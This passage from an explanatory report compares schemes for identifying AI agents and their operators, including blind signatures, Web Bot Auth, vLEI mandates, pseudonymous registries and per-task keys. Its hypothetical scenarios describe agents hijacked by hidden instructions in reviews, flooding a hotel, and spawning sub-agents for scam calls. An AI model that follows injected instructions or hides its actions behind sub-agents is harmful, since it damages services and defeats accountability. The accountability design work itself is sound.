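Separate keys also don't hide what Maria reveals in other ways. If she gives both companies her name or the same payment card, they can match their records without an SID. To an outsider, someone who uses 20 keys for privacy also looks much like an attacker with 20 keys, and the method that exposed Sybil reviewers on ERC-8004 could work on Maria too. It traces who first paid into each wallet, so it would link her wallets if she filled them all from the same account.

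### One identifier per person in each field

As a compromise, Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person exactly one identifier per "arena", a group of services that share records. Maria would have one for all hotels and an unrelated one for all pharmacies. Hotels could then warn one another about her agent, and she couldn't start again under a new identifier. But hotels and pharmacies couldn't use the identifiers to match their logs.

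An issuer has to check who Maria is and refuse her a second identifier. To keep the issuer from learning which identifier is hers, the scheme uses a blind signature, in which the issuer signs something it can't read. As an example, suppose the toy RSA key from earlier belongs to the issuer, with the public numbers 33 and 3 and the private number 7, and Maria's identifier for hotels is 5.

1. Maria's software picks a secret number, 2. It raises 2 to the 3rd power to get 8, multiplies this by 5 to get 40, and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 7.
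2. Maria proves who she is and sends the 7. The issuer checks that she has no hotel identifier yet, signs the 7 with its private key and returns 28.
3. Maria's software divides 28 by the secret number, 2, and gets 14.

The result, 14, is the issuer's signature on 5. Any hotel can check this by cubing 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The issuer saw only the 7, which could have come from a different identifier and a different secret. The issuer might still guess which identifier is Maria's if a new one appears at a hotel minutes after her visit. Friedman and Resnick therefore advise waiting a random time before using a new identifier.

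This gives hotels a shared record without letting everyone see Maria's life. But it depends on an issuer that can tell people apart, so Douceur's result still applies. It also handles lost keys badly, because the issuer doesn't know which identifier to cancel. If Maria loses her private key, the issuer can either shut her out of hotel bookings for good or give her a second identifier, which a cheat could also get by claiming to have lost his key.

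A blind signature also prevents the issuer from naming the person behind an identifier after serious harm. Hadfield and colleagues want a registry to be able to name that person, so they propose pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. These differ for each counterparty, but the registry can trace them to a responsible person.

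## Tying an agent's key to an identifiable operator

Tor's designers wanted to hide who runs a .onion service, whereas a registry of operators can reveal the person behind an identifier. A reader can recognise a newspaper's .onion tip line for years without learning who runs it. But when Maria's instance books 40 rooms at Lupa Hotels and nobody turns up, the hotel needs a company or person it can telephone, bill or take to court. It can recognise the instance by its SID, but the key behind the SID is a random number that contains no information about Tern. Somebody has to add a binding between the key and the operator.

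### Why both sides have to sign

Lupa needs Tern's signature as well as the instance's to confirm that Tern is its operator. A scammer's agent can also sign the message "Tern Travel is my operator" with its own key, run up a bill and leave Lupa to send it to Tern.

Tern's signature isn't enough by itself, because any company can claim an agent whose SID it has seen. A rival called Corvo Travel could sign "the agent with SID A is ours" and point to the instance's eleven good stays when it asks another hotel chain for credit. Corvo can't produce a signature from the agent's key, so both keys should sign the same statement:

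```
agent:       SID A
operator:    Tern Travel, SID T
valid:       1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027
signatures:  one with the agent's key, one with Tern's key
```

The dates limit how long Tern answers for an agent that it may later hand over to someone else.

An x0x certificate has only the user's signature, so a user could certify a stranger's agent. The agent can confirm the link by signing a message that includes the certificate. The SID handshake already does roughly this, since Tern signs a permit that names the instance, and the instance signs the message that contains the permit.

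Other schemes leave out the agent's key. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes numbers for AI systems that write scientific papers. Each number, such as AICID-5282-9748-4313-4513, leads to a public record of the model and its human operator, who must log in with an ORCID account to register it. Because the record has no public key, anyone could put the number on a fabricated paper, and the journal would pursue an innocent operator. The operator's identity may also be poorly verified, since Vidal and Monperrus note that ORCID sometimes verifies people only by email.

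The two signatures prove to Lupa only that the two keys belong together. Lupa still needs evidence that SID T belongs to the company Tern Travel.

### Certificates for .onion addresses

Tor users faced this problem before it arose for AI agents. A certificate is a signed statement from a company called a certificate authority that a public key belongs with a name. The certificates that Hall and Markham argued about in 2015 named the owner of an onion service. The authority had to check that the organisation legally existed, had requested the certificate and controlled the address. Readers of a newspaper's onion site could then see its legal name, but an anonymous service couldn't get a certificate at all.

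The industry later allowed certificates that prove only control of the address. Misell (2025), in *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Extensions for ".onion" Special-Use Domain Names*, sets out how to issue them automatically. The document is an IETF standard, also known as RFC 9799. One of its methods works as follows:

1. The service requests a certificate for its address, and the authority replies with a random number.
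2. The service puts this number and a random number of its own into a form, and signs the form with the private key behind its address.
3. The authority checks that the public key on the form is the one in the address, that the signature is valid, and that the form contains the number it sent within the last 30 days.
4. The service submits a different public key, and the authority issues the certificate for that one.

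This is the same kind of challenge that Lupa sends to Maria's instance. The form has a field for the applicant's name, but Misell forbids authorities from validating its contents.

Much of the document's privacy advice helps operators stay hidden. It recommends that they contact the certificate authority through Tor, give a pseudonymous email address, and use a separate account key for each service if they don't want the authority to link the services. Misell also suggests that private services avoid publicly trusted certificates, because these appear in public logs, which reveal that the service exists.

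The later certificates therefore don't help anyone find an operator. They give a visitor's browser information that the Tor client has already derived from the address, so they are useful mainly for software that expects a certificate.

A corrupt authority could certify the tip line's address for an impostor, but this would achieve little because Tor connects readers only to whoever controls the key in the address. It would be more dangerous for the authority to certify an impostor's own address as the newspaper's, because readers cannot use the address to check the company name. A service can list the authorities it allows to certify it, but a corrupt authority can ignore the list.

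### Keys on the operator's website

In a scheme called Web Bot Auth, the operator vouches for its agents' keys by publishing them on its own website. The IETF approved a working group for it on 23 October 2025, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. The group planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026 but adopted the central draft only on 1 September. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, an early planning page, put most uses by AI agents out of scope because they were too uncertain, but the current draft begins with AI assistants.

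That draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, has the company that provides an agent sign the agent's requests. For Tern it would work like this:

1. Tern lists its public keys in a file at a standard place on tern-travel.com.
2. Each request from Tern's agents names tern-travel.com and includes a hash of the signing key, a creation time and an expiry time. The signature covers these and Lupa's domain name.
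3. Lupa fetches the file over an encrypted connection, finds the key that matches the hash and checks the signature. It saves the file for later requests.

Tern claims the key by publishing it, and the holder of the key names Tern in every request, so the link runs in both directions. Corvo would gain little by copying the file to its own website, because Tern's agents never name Corvo. Meunier and Major also recommend using each key to sign the file together with the domain name, so that someone who receives only the file can tell whether it was copied from another site.

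A careless check can still accept a key that Tern never published. Suppose Lupa saves every key it has fetched in one list, sorted by hash. An attacker publishes a key on his own website and makes an ordinary request to Lupa, which saves the key. He then uses that key to sign a second request that names tern-travel.com. If Lupa looks up only the hash, it finds the attacker's key, accepts the signature and blames Tern. Tern can't notice, because Lupa never fetches Tern's file. The draft therefore requires Lupa to look up the website and the key as a pair.

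Tern could use one key for all its customers' instances. The draft recommends separate keys for agents that a provider wants to distinguish, but it advises against keys tied to individual people because others could use those keys to track them. It also says services should limit how many keys they accept in one file, so Tern couldn't list 100,000 instances in a single file. Free software for signing requests is already available in several programming languages, as are plug-ins that let common web servers check signed requests.

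This scheme uses the web address as the identifier, so Tern can replace a key without losing its record. If Lupa can't fetch the file but has the key from another source, it uses the key's hash as the identifier. Like an SID, the hash works without the website but changes when the key does.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the draft provides no way to revoke them. Tern can delete the key from its file, but Lupa will accept the key until its saved copy of the file expires, which takes 24 hours in the draft's example. Lupa must also keep its copy if a fetch fails, or an outage at Tern would lock out all of Tern's agents. A thief who could keep tern-travel.com offline might therefore be able to use the key for longer.

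The minimum signature also doesn't cover the page address or the contents of the request, so someone who intercepted a price search could attach its signature to a booking at Lupa. They could do this until the signature expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Agents can prevent it by signing the page address, the type of request and a hash of the contents.

The most important limitation is that a domain does not identify a legal person. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". A scammer can register a domain under a false name, use it for a month and drop it. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, lets a signer publish a description of itself, but the signer writes it. Web Bot Auth works best when Lupa already knows which company owns the domain, for example from a contract with Tern.

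### Credentials for companies and their officers

The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code for companies and other organisations that can sign contracts. The G20 countries and the Financial Stability Board introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis, during which regulators struggled to tell which firms were exposed to which. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) explains that accredited issuers assign the codes and publish each holder's legal name, address and parent companies. Holders must renew this information every year.

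The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the system, also offers a version with cryptographic keys, the verifiable LEI or vLEI. It uses KERI, so holders can replace their keys and keep their identifiers. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper that is not the foundation's official position, proposes extending these credentials to agents. In its main example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a set limit. Applied to Tern, the scheme would have these steps:

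1. An issuer approved by GLEIF gives Tern a credential that links its LEI to its KERI identifier.
2. Tern's head of operations receives a credential for her role in the company.
3. She issues Maria's instance an Agent Mandate Credential, which permits hotel bookings up to €300 until 31 May.
4. The instance sends Lupa all three credentials with its signed booking.
5. Lupa checks the whole chain, confirms that nobody has revoked the mandate, and compares the booking with its terms.

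GLEIF leans towards making the agent's identifier a delegated one under the officer's key log. The officer and the agent instance would then each confirm the link in their KERI records, and the link would exist from the instance's creation.

This arrangement ties the agent to a particular employee. If the head of operations resigned, Tern would probably have to give her agents new identifiers, because a delegated identifier can't switch to another delegator. Lupa also learns her name, although it may care only about the company.

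A valid mandate doesn't show how much of it the agent has already used. Maria's instance could show the €300 mandate to Lupa and to another hotel chain, and book a €250 room at each. Both chains would find it valid, and Maria would owe €500. GLEIF therefore separates the mandate's fixed terms from facts that change, such as the amount spent. A card network can check available funds at every payment, but on open payment systems no single company sees everything an agent buys. The paper considers several places to run this check, including the customer's bank, the payment network and the customer's own servers, but doesn't choose one.

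It also leaves open whether an agent may pass its mandate to sub-agents, and how to prove that the agent is running the configuration the officer approved. For business payments, it favours companies keeping their agents' keys on their own systems. If a cloud company holds the keys, a court can compel it to use them and an attacker can steal them.

So far the evidence that this works for agents comes from prototypes. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) describes Agent-Anchor, a runner-up in a hackathon category in December 2025. It lets a customer check during a phone call whether a voice agent represents the company it claims to. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood), an Internet-Draft, proposes a similar chain from company to officer to agent.

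Kech argues that companies should adopt organisational identity now because methods for identifying the changing models inside agents aren't ready for production. He is GLEIF's chief executive, so he has an interest in that conclusion. The argument is still sound for payments, where the payee mainly needs to know which company will honour the debt.

A bigger obstacle is that few businesses have an LEI. Birch puts the number of LEIs at just over three million, or about one for every 200 of the more than 625 million businesses in one commercial database. Most holders have one only because regulators require it, and Maria wouldn't have one if she ran an agent on her own laptop. An LEI also doesn't guarantee that its holder can pay. A fraudster could register a company with no assets, get an LEI for it and sign mandates that pass every check.

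### A registry that can name the operator

With a vLEI, every service that checks the agent learns who is behind it. Hadfield and colleagues propose hiding the name until somebody has a good reason to ask. Participants at a workshop in August 2026 designed their system of pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. The proposal doesn't specify the cryptography. One way to build it would be with a separate key for each service:

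1. Maria proves who she is to the registry and gives it a long-term public key.
2. Her software generates a new key pair for each service and signs each new public key with the long-term private key.
3. The registry stores these signatures and certifies each new key as traceable, without naming Maria.
4. Her instance shows Lupa the certificate and answers a challenge.
5. If something goes wrong, Lupa sends the SID and its evidence to the registry, which looks up the name.

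The parties would know different things:

```
Lupa:      SID A is traceable
airline:   SID B is traceable
registry:  SID A and SID B belong to Maria
```

If Maria requested a certificate each time she tried a new service, the registry might guess from the timing where she was using the certificate. She could instead collect 50 certificates in advance. The registry would know that the keys were hers, but not where she used them until a service asked about one.

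The proposal traces an identifier to the agent's principal. For the 40 rooms, that would be Maria, even if a fault in Tern's software had caused the bookings. Hadfield and colleagues also describe an "agent profile" that lists the company providing the agent, its models and what it is authorised to do. Lupa should be able to reach that company first and learn Maria's name only if it needs her.

Under the proposal, a neutral third party would protect the names by holding the sensitive data and releasing it only through due process of law. Splitting the data between two organisations would be safer. Suppose Maria's registration number is 42. The registry gives one organisation a random number, 65, and gives the other 77. These add up to 142, and the last two digits are Maria's number. Either share alone is compatible with every number from 0 to 99, so a court would have to order both organisations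 to cooperate. But the registry must also delete its original record, and outsiders cannot be sure that it has.

A corrupt registry could sell Maria's name or hand it to a government without a court order. It might also try to frame her by claiming that a scammer's SID was hers. The signatures from step 2 protect her against that if courts and services insist on seeing them, because the registry can't forge her signature on the scammer's key. The registry could still take a bribe to certify a key with nobody behind it, and Lupa would find out only when it asked for the name.

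Tor has no equivalent risk of disclosure. Police can't seize a list of who owns which .onion address, because nobody has to keep one.

### Proving that an unnamed person exists

An agent can also prove that a verified person is behind it without giving anyone the means to name that person. The blind signature from the hotel example is one method. Another combines a public list with a zero-knowledge proof:

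```
Maria's entry on the list = hash(secret)
her tag for Lupa          = hash(secret | "lupahotels.example")
her tag for the airline   = hash(secret | "airline.example")
```

Maria's software chooses a long random secret. An issuer checks that she is a real person who hasn't registered before, and adds the hash of her secret to the list. When her instance contacts Lupa, it sends its tag and a proof that the tag and an entry on the list come from the same secret. The proof doesn't reveal which entry. It should also cover the instance's public key, or a thief could copy the proof and attach it to another agent.

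Lupa sees the same tag every time Maria's agent returns, even under a new SID, so one person can't pose as a hundred customers or escape a ban by changing SIDs. The airline sees a different tag and can't match it to Lupa's. Maria's privacy depends on the length of the list. With a million entries, Lupa learns only that she is one of a million people, but a list of three would nearly identify her.

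The weak point is that people can lend or sell their secrets. A scammer who paid 100 people for theirs would get 100 tags at every hotel, and nobody could trace the tags afterwards. That risk may be acceptable for a hotel room booked with a deposit, but hardly for a $50,000 transfer.

As a compromise, Maria's software can encrypt her name with the public key of a tracing authority. It then proves to Lupa, without revealing the name, that the encrypted name is the one the issuer verified. Lupa stores the encrypted name but can't read it, and asks the tracing authority to decrypt it after a fraud. No registry has to record which identifiers Maria uses, but anyone who steals the authority's private key can read every encrypted name they find.

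### What each link costs

| Link | Who issues it | What they check | Who learns the operator | Who can revoke it | What a corrupt or coerced issuer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .onion certificate with a company name | Certificate authority | The company's legal existence and control of the address | Everyone | The authority | Put a real company's name on an impostor's address |
| .onion certificate without a name | Certificate authority | Control of the address | Nobody | The authority | Certify the address for somebody without its key |
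| Web Bot Auth | The operator, through its website | Services check the domain and the key | Everyone learns the domain, but not necessarily the company | The operator, once saved copies expire | Publish false keys, if it controls the domain |
| vLEI mandate | An approved issuer for the company, an officer for the agent | The company, the officer's role and the mandate | Every service that checks, including the officer's name | The officer for the mandate, issuers for the credentials above it | Vouch for a false company or officer |
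| Pairwise pseudonymous identifier | Registry | The responsible person's identity | The registry, and others after a justified request | The registry | Expose people or certify invented ones |
| Proof of an unnamed person | Keeper of the list | That the person is real and new to the list | Nobody | The keeper, by removing an entry | Add invented people or refuse real ones |

An agent keeps most of the benefits of a self-certifying identifier if a separate document links its key to its operator. An onion service that loses its certificate keeps its address, and visitors can still check the key for themselves. A registry could work the same way. If it withdrew its certificate for SID A, Lupa could still recognise Maria's instance and find its eleven stays, but would have no one to contact about the next stay.

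Web Bot Auth uses the web address as the identifier, so the record stays with the domain, as it does with AIP's domain-based names. Tern can still create keys without anyone's permission, and any service can check them without a prior agreement with Tern.

A vLEI mandate preserves more of the agent's cryptographic independence, since neither GLEIF nor its issuers can sign as the agent or rewrite its key log. But the agent can't move to another operator under the same delegated identifier, and it needs the backing of a company with an LEI.

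Pairwise identifiers, which are different for each service, prevent services from matching their records about a person, as separate keys do. Proofs that an unnamed person is behind an agent also prevent this, and only these proofs hide the person's activity from the issuer as well.

Requiring an identifiable operator weakens free entry more than any other advantage, because someone has to verify the company or person. Douceur showed that strangers can't do this reliably without an authority. If Lupa required a verified operator for every booking, the issuers would decide who could use an agent at all. Lupa could instead require one only for large bookings, so that Maria could still run an agent on her laptop and book one room with a new SID and a deposit.

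## What is lost when only the operator can be identified

Lupa Hotels can bill a verified operator but may still be unable to tell that operator's agents apart. Web Bot Auth would let Tern sign every request from every customer's instance with the same key.

### Four combinations

A service may know who runs an agent without being able to recognise the agent, and the reverse is also possible:

| | Services can recognise the individual agent | Services can't tell it from others |
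|---|---|---|
| Operator known | A registered agent with its own key | A web crawler that signs with its company's key |
| Operator unknown | A .onion service | An unsigned request |

A company may run thousands of copies of a web crawler, a program that fetches pages, for example for a search engine. The copies all do the same job for the same owner, so a website rarely needs to know which one fetched a page. Tern's instances, however, work for different people and read different reviews, so one can go wrong while the others work correctly.

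According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), companies that sell identity software treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement and tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. The paper disputes that accountability requires this, and presents China's national identity layer for agents as a counterexample.

### One faulty agent among 1,000

Suppose Tern runs 1,000 agents for 1,000 customers and signs all their requests with one key. Each agent normally sends Lupa six price searches a minute. Then one of them reads a review with hidden instructions and starts sending 6,000 faulty requests a minute:

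```
999 agents × 6 requests   =   5,994
1 agent × 6,000 requests  =   6,000
total per minute          =  11,994
```

Lupa's server can answer 6,000 requests a minute. If it chooses which to answer at random, about half of the honest agents' searches fail, and the faulty agent still gets about 3,000 requests through. If Lupa blocks the key, it stops the flood but also turns away the 999 honest agents. It could look for other clues to which agent is faulty, such as network addresses or quirks in the requests. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that these work poorly for agents because a platform's agents run the same software on the same hardware behind a small range of addresses.

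If every agent has its own key, Lupa receives six requests from each of 999 keys and 6,000 from one other. It blocks that key and can answer the rest.

Lupa also reports the flood to Tern and attaches a few of the signed requests. If Tern's logs record which instance sent each request, Tern can find the responsible instance in seconds, and the shared key does little harm. Without such logs, Tern can stop half of its agents, ask Lupa whether the flood continues, and keep halving the group that could be responsible. For 1,000 agents this takes ten rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024, and the first round interrupts service for 500 customers. With separate keys, the signed requests in Lupa's report would already identify the agent.

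Suppose Lupa loses a day's bookings to the flood and the case goes to court. The signatures identify Tern, which may be all Lupa needs to claim damages. But an investigator who wants to know whether Tern's software or a customer's instructions caused the flood has to find out which instance sent the requests. If Tern's instances share a key, the main evidence is Tern's logs, which Tern can edit and may have a reason to. A signature from the instance's own key is better evidence, but only if Tern has no copy of the private key. Otherwise, Tern could have made the signature itself. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the expertise to answer a false accusation based on an ID, and they advise investigators not to rely on IDs alone.

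A website may block a whole group because of one member. Naylor, Mukerjee and Steenkiste (2014) recall in *Balancing Accountability and Privacy in the Network* that Wikipedia banned all of Qatar in 2006 after one user vandalised an article, because the country's only internet provider sent everyone's traffic through a single address. Agents that work through a browser are already being blocked likewise. According to Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), websites can't tell agents serving individual users from those flooding the site, so many block both.

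### Shutdown, histories and sub-agents

The recommendation agent in Chan and colleagues' shutdown scenario disrupts several services at once. If its requests identified only Tern, a discussion forum, a search engine and a shop might each complain to Tern, which couldn't tell whether it had one faulty agent or three. The same SID in all three reports would show that it was one agent. Separate keys for each service would also work, as long as Tern kept a list of which keys belonged to which instance. The user could stop the agent too, but Chan and colleagues point out that users may be careless or have many agents running in the background.

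With a shared key, Lupa can keep only one record for all of Tern's agents. Suppose 999 of them have made eleven good bookings each, and the last has made 40 bookings for guests who never arrived:

```
good bookings        = 999 × 11 = 10,989
missed bookings      = 40
share that went bad  = 40 / 11,029 ≈ 0.4%
```

Based on that record, Lupa would keep waiving the deposit for all 1,000 agents, including the one whose guests never turn up. Separate records would expose that agent at once. One advantage of the shared record is that a new Tern agent inherits it on its first day, so honest newcomers don't have to pay the deposits that services charge to guard against whitewashing.

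Links between agents matter most in the scam-call scenario, in which one agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make the calls. Suppose the telephone company has records of two of them:

```
with links:      call 1   agent A7 at company A, created by agent C3
                 call 2   agent B2 at company B, created by agent C3

operators only:  call 1   company A
                 call 2   company B
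```

In the first version, both calls lead to agent C3 and the person who set it up, but in the second they look unrelated. Police could get a warrant for company A's logs, learn that its customer was company C, and ask company C which of its thousands of agents had placed the order. They might still reach the scammer, but only if every company had kept good logs.

A scammer could avoid the links by choosing companies that don't issue IDs or by running the agents himself, so Chan and colleagues suggest that telephone companies could refuse service to agents without IDs. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is meant to let investigators reconstruct the whole chain from a user's request to the final action, because ordinary logs are sometimes not enough.

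### The software or the running copy

The same issue has come up at the IETF with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use somebody's account at another service without the password. OAuth assigns an identifier to each registered program, called a client, and Flanagan reports that a joint session at IETF 127 discussed what this identifier refers to. The people who work on these standards have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from a running instance of it.

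McGuinness points out in *client instances are actors not new clients* that this mattered less when a client was a server set up by hand and left running for years. An agent platform registers once and runs many agents under the same identifier. He writes in the Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (2026) that "every agent session collapses into one identity", which makes it hard to audit agents or contain abuse.

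His remedy is for a party called an attester, usually the platform itself, to give each instance its own identifier. For Maria's instance it might be:

```
https://attester.tern-travel.example/instances/88213
```

McGuinness forbids attesters from computing this identifier from a key. He regards a key as something to bind to an identity, not as the identity itself, so an instance can change its key and keep its name. An investigator can also ask the attester which session the name refers to. An SID has neither advantage. But with McGuinness's identifier, services have to trust the attester not to give Maria's number to another instance later, which would ruin the record. They also can't detect an attester that gives one number to a pool of agents. SIDs have this second problem too, because nothing stops Tern from putting the same private key in 1,000 agents.

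The design keeps some links between agents. When an agent creates a sub-agent that needs its own token, that token also names the creator, so a hijacked agent can't hide its identity by working through sub-agents. This holds only for steps that follow McGuinness's rules. Chains that cross platforms depend on agreements between the companies involved, and the scam in Chan and colleagues' scenario could easily cross several platforms.

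Another draft, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), treats an agent as a workload, or running piece of software, that needs its own identifier and credentials. Flanagan, more cautiously, asks what a service needs to know about a sub-agent and doubts that everyone in a transaction needs all of that information. A hotel does need to recognise an agent, at least while the agent has a booking open.

### The case for identifying only operators

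The simplest argument for identifying only the operator is that courts hold people and companies liable, not software. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question for the law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots and AI systems cause harm. If Tern must pay for any harm its agents cause, Lupa can leave Tern to work out which agent was at fault.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, quote Balkin and disagree. They accept that the law needs "thin" identity, which links an AI's action to a human, but they also want "thick" identity, which separates AIs into lasting agents that have coherent goals and that the law can punish directly. They use the analogy of a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If courts could punish only Wal-Mart, the employee would have no reason to prevent the crime, despite being best placed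 to do so. Likewise, an operator can't watch every decision its agents make, because agents that needed so much supervision would save it no work.

This argument works only if agents respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues expect competent agents to avoid harmful acts if the penalty would set back their goals. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues write that an AI can't be sanctioned or held answerable for its actions. Their view seems closer to the truth for an agent like Maria's, which has no money of its own and may not remember what it did yesterday. But Lupa can block a faulty agent without deterring it, so telling agents apart is still useful in practice even if punishing them is pointless.

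A key for each instance wouldn't provide thick identity. Seventeen copies with separate keys may all pursue one goal, and a single instance may change its goals after reading a malicious web page. To hold AIs responsible, Arbel and colleagues therefore propose identifying a company instead of every copy. Humans would own this "A-corp", and AIs would run it. It would act through a digital certificate, and the AI in charge could pass limited powers to others. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI to share control only with AIs whose goals match its own, because the company could lose its money and computing power if it chose badly.

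In Duda and colleagues' framework, agents have their own keys but "are not expected to maintain long-term reputations". Lupa would trust Maria's instance because Lupa trusts Tern, perhaps through Tern's domain name or a broker that both companies use. This makes sense for short-lived agents. If a sub-agent runs for five minutes and never calls again, a record of it has no predictive value. Otsuka and colleagues add that many agents have no lasting memory between sessions, which leaves little for a continuous identity to attach to.

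The best level for a record also depends on the cause of the fault. If a hidden instruction corrupted one instance, a record of that instance is most useful. If Tern's software or the model caused it, the other 999 agents may fail in the same way, so Lupa would do better to keep a record for Tern or for the model. A hash of the model can label the model's record. Ramil and colleagues call this hash a partial identifier because it groups agents of the same release but can't tell them apart.

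Operator-level signatures also protect users. When 1,000 customers share Tern's key, the signature doesn't help Lupa and the airline match their records about Maria. Cloudflare supports Web Bot Auth for identifying platforms but opposes extending it to their individual users, calling the privacy risk unacceptable. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders might also use an agent's ID to target its user. Advertisers could learn an agent's habits and steer its purchases, and political groups could try to influence its user's vote.

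Privacy and selective blocking are compatible, however. Cloudflare describes anonymous credentials that would let Lupa cut off one agent without being able to recognise it:

1. Each of Tern's agents receives one credential with a hidden counter, set to 50 for instance.
2. With each request, the agent reveals a random number from the credential and proves that the counter is above zero, without revealing its value.
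3. The server checks that it has never seen the random number before. It then returns a new credential with a new random number and a counter lowered by one.

The agent needs a fresh credential for every request, and the server can't link one to the next. If Lupa refused to replace the credential after a faulty request, the agent would have nothing to present next time, provided Tern made sure the agent couldn't collect another. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system with a similar aim.

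This repairs the damage to the other 999 agents, but little else. Lupa can't build a history for the agent or show that two faulty requests came from the same agent. It also can't tell Tern which instance to shut down.

### A new key for each task

Tern could instead give an agent a new key pair for each task and sign the public key. When Maria asks for a hotel room, her instance might receive this certificate:

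```
operator:   tern-travel.com
task key:   K1
valid:      3 December 2026, 14:00 to 14:30
created by: none
sealed:     hash(88213 | random number)
signature:  made with Tern's key
```

Lupa checks Tern's signature and sends the instance a challenge to answer with the task key. If the instance creates a sub-agent, Tern signs a second certificate that lists K1 in the "created by" line.

The "sealed" line contains a hash of Maria's instance number and a long random number, so Lupa can't read the instance number or find it by guessing. After an incident, Tern reveals both numbers and Lupa recomputes the hash. Tern can't then blame a different instance, although it could have sealed the wrong number.

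The table compares this arrangement with a shared key and with a lasting key for each agent:

| What Lupa or an investigator wants | One key for all agents | A key for each task | A lasting key for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To block one agent | Must block all | Works until the task ends | Works until the agent gets a new key |
| A history of the agent | Only the operator's average | Only within the task | Yes |
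| Links to sub-agents | No | Within one operator; across operators, only if both cooperate | Same, if certificates name the creator |
| A target for shutdown | The operator must search | The operator looks up the task key | The operator looks up the agent's key |
| Evidence of which agent acted | The operator's logs | A signature from the task key, and the operator's word on whose it was | A signature from the agent's key |

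Task keys therefore repair most of the damage during an incident, but they don't give an agent a history. An instance that made 40 false bookings this morning can return this afternoon with a new key. Lupa wouldn't recognise it, and could only become stricter with all of Tern's agents. That may be enough if Tern values its reputation and removes bad agents itself, but not if Tern is careless or is protecting a profitable customer.

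Neither of the last two columns solves the problem of forks, although with task keys the confusion ends when the key expires.

### The Accountable and Private Internet Protocol

Network researchers met the same conflict over the source address, the part of each internet packet that identifies its sender. In 2008, *Accountable Internet Protocol (AIP)*, by Andersen, Balakrishnan and colleagues, proposed making each computer's address from a hash of its public key. Routers could challenge a computer to prove that it had sent a packet. A victim could also send a signed order to stop, which the attacking computer's network card would obey even if an intruder controlled the rest of the machine.

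Naylor and colleagues objected that this linked everything a computer sent to one identity, which left no room for privacy. Their alternative, the Accountable and Private Internet Protocol or APIP, splits the source address in two. A return address tells the recipient where to reply, and the sender can hide it from the network. An accountability address leads to a delegate, a company that vouches for the sender's traffic. It works as follows:

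1. The sender transmits a packet and gives its delegate a fingerprint of it, which is a kind of hash.
2. A router on the way asks the delegate whether it vouches for the packet, and drops the packet if not.
3. If the traffic is malicious, the recipient sends the delegate a signed request to stop it.
4. The delegate stops vouching for that traffic, so routers block it the next time they check, perhaps within 30 seconds.
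5. The delegate contacts the sender, who may not know that the machine is infected. It can end the contract if the sender refuses to fix the problem.

The recipient gets the attack stopped without learning who sent it. Tern could act as the delegate for its agents. Many of those agents' users would also not know that anything was wrong.

In APIP, Naylor and colleagues also gave each client a pool of labels to switch between, much as Maria's instance would switch between task keys. If all of a delegate's clients shared one label, each would be hidden among the rest, but routers would have to block them together. Giving each client a permanent label would let routers block one alone, but observers could then follow everything that client did.

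The two schemes differ in how quickly the operator can withdraw its support. An APIP router regularly checks with the delegate, so the delegate can cut off a client within one checking interval. Lupa can check a task certificate without contacting Tern, but it will keep accepting the certificate until 14:30 unless Tern warns it. Tern can shorten the certificate's lifetime, but it must then sign more often.

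Both schemes also depend on who may vouch. If anyone can be a delegate, infected computers can vouch for one another and ignore every request to stop. Naylor and colleagues expected trusted organisations to publish lists of acceptable delegates, which would bring back a form of central approval. People who run their own agents also don't share an operator key with other customers. If Maria signs task keys on her laptop, she is the only customer behind her operator key, so every service that sees the key can recognise her.
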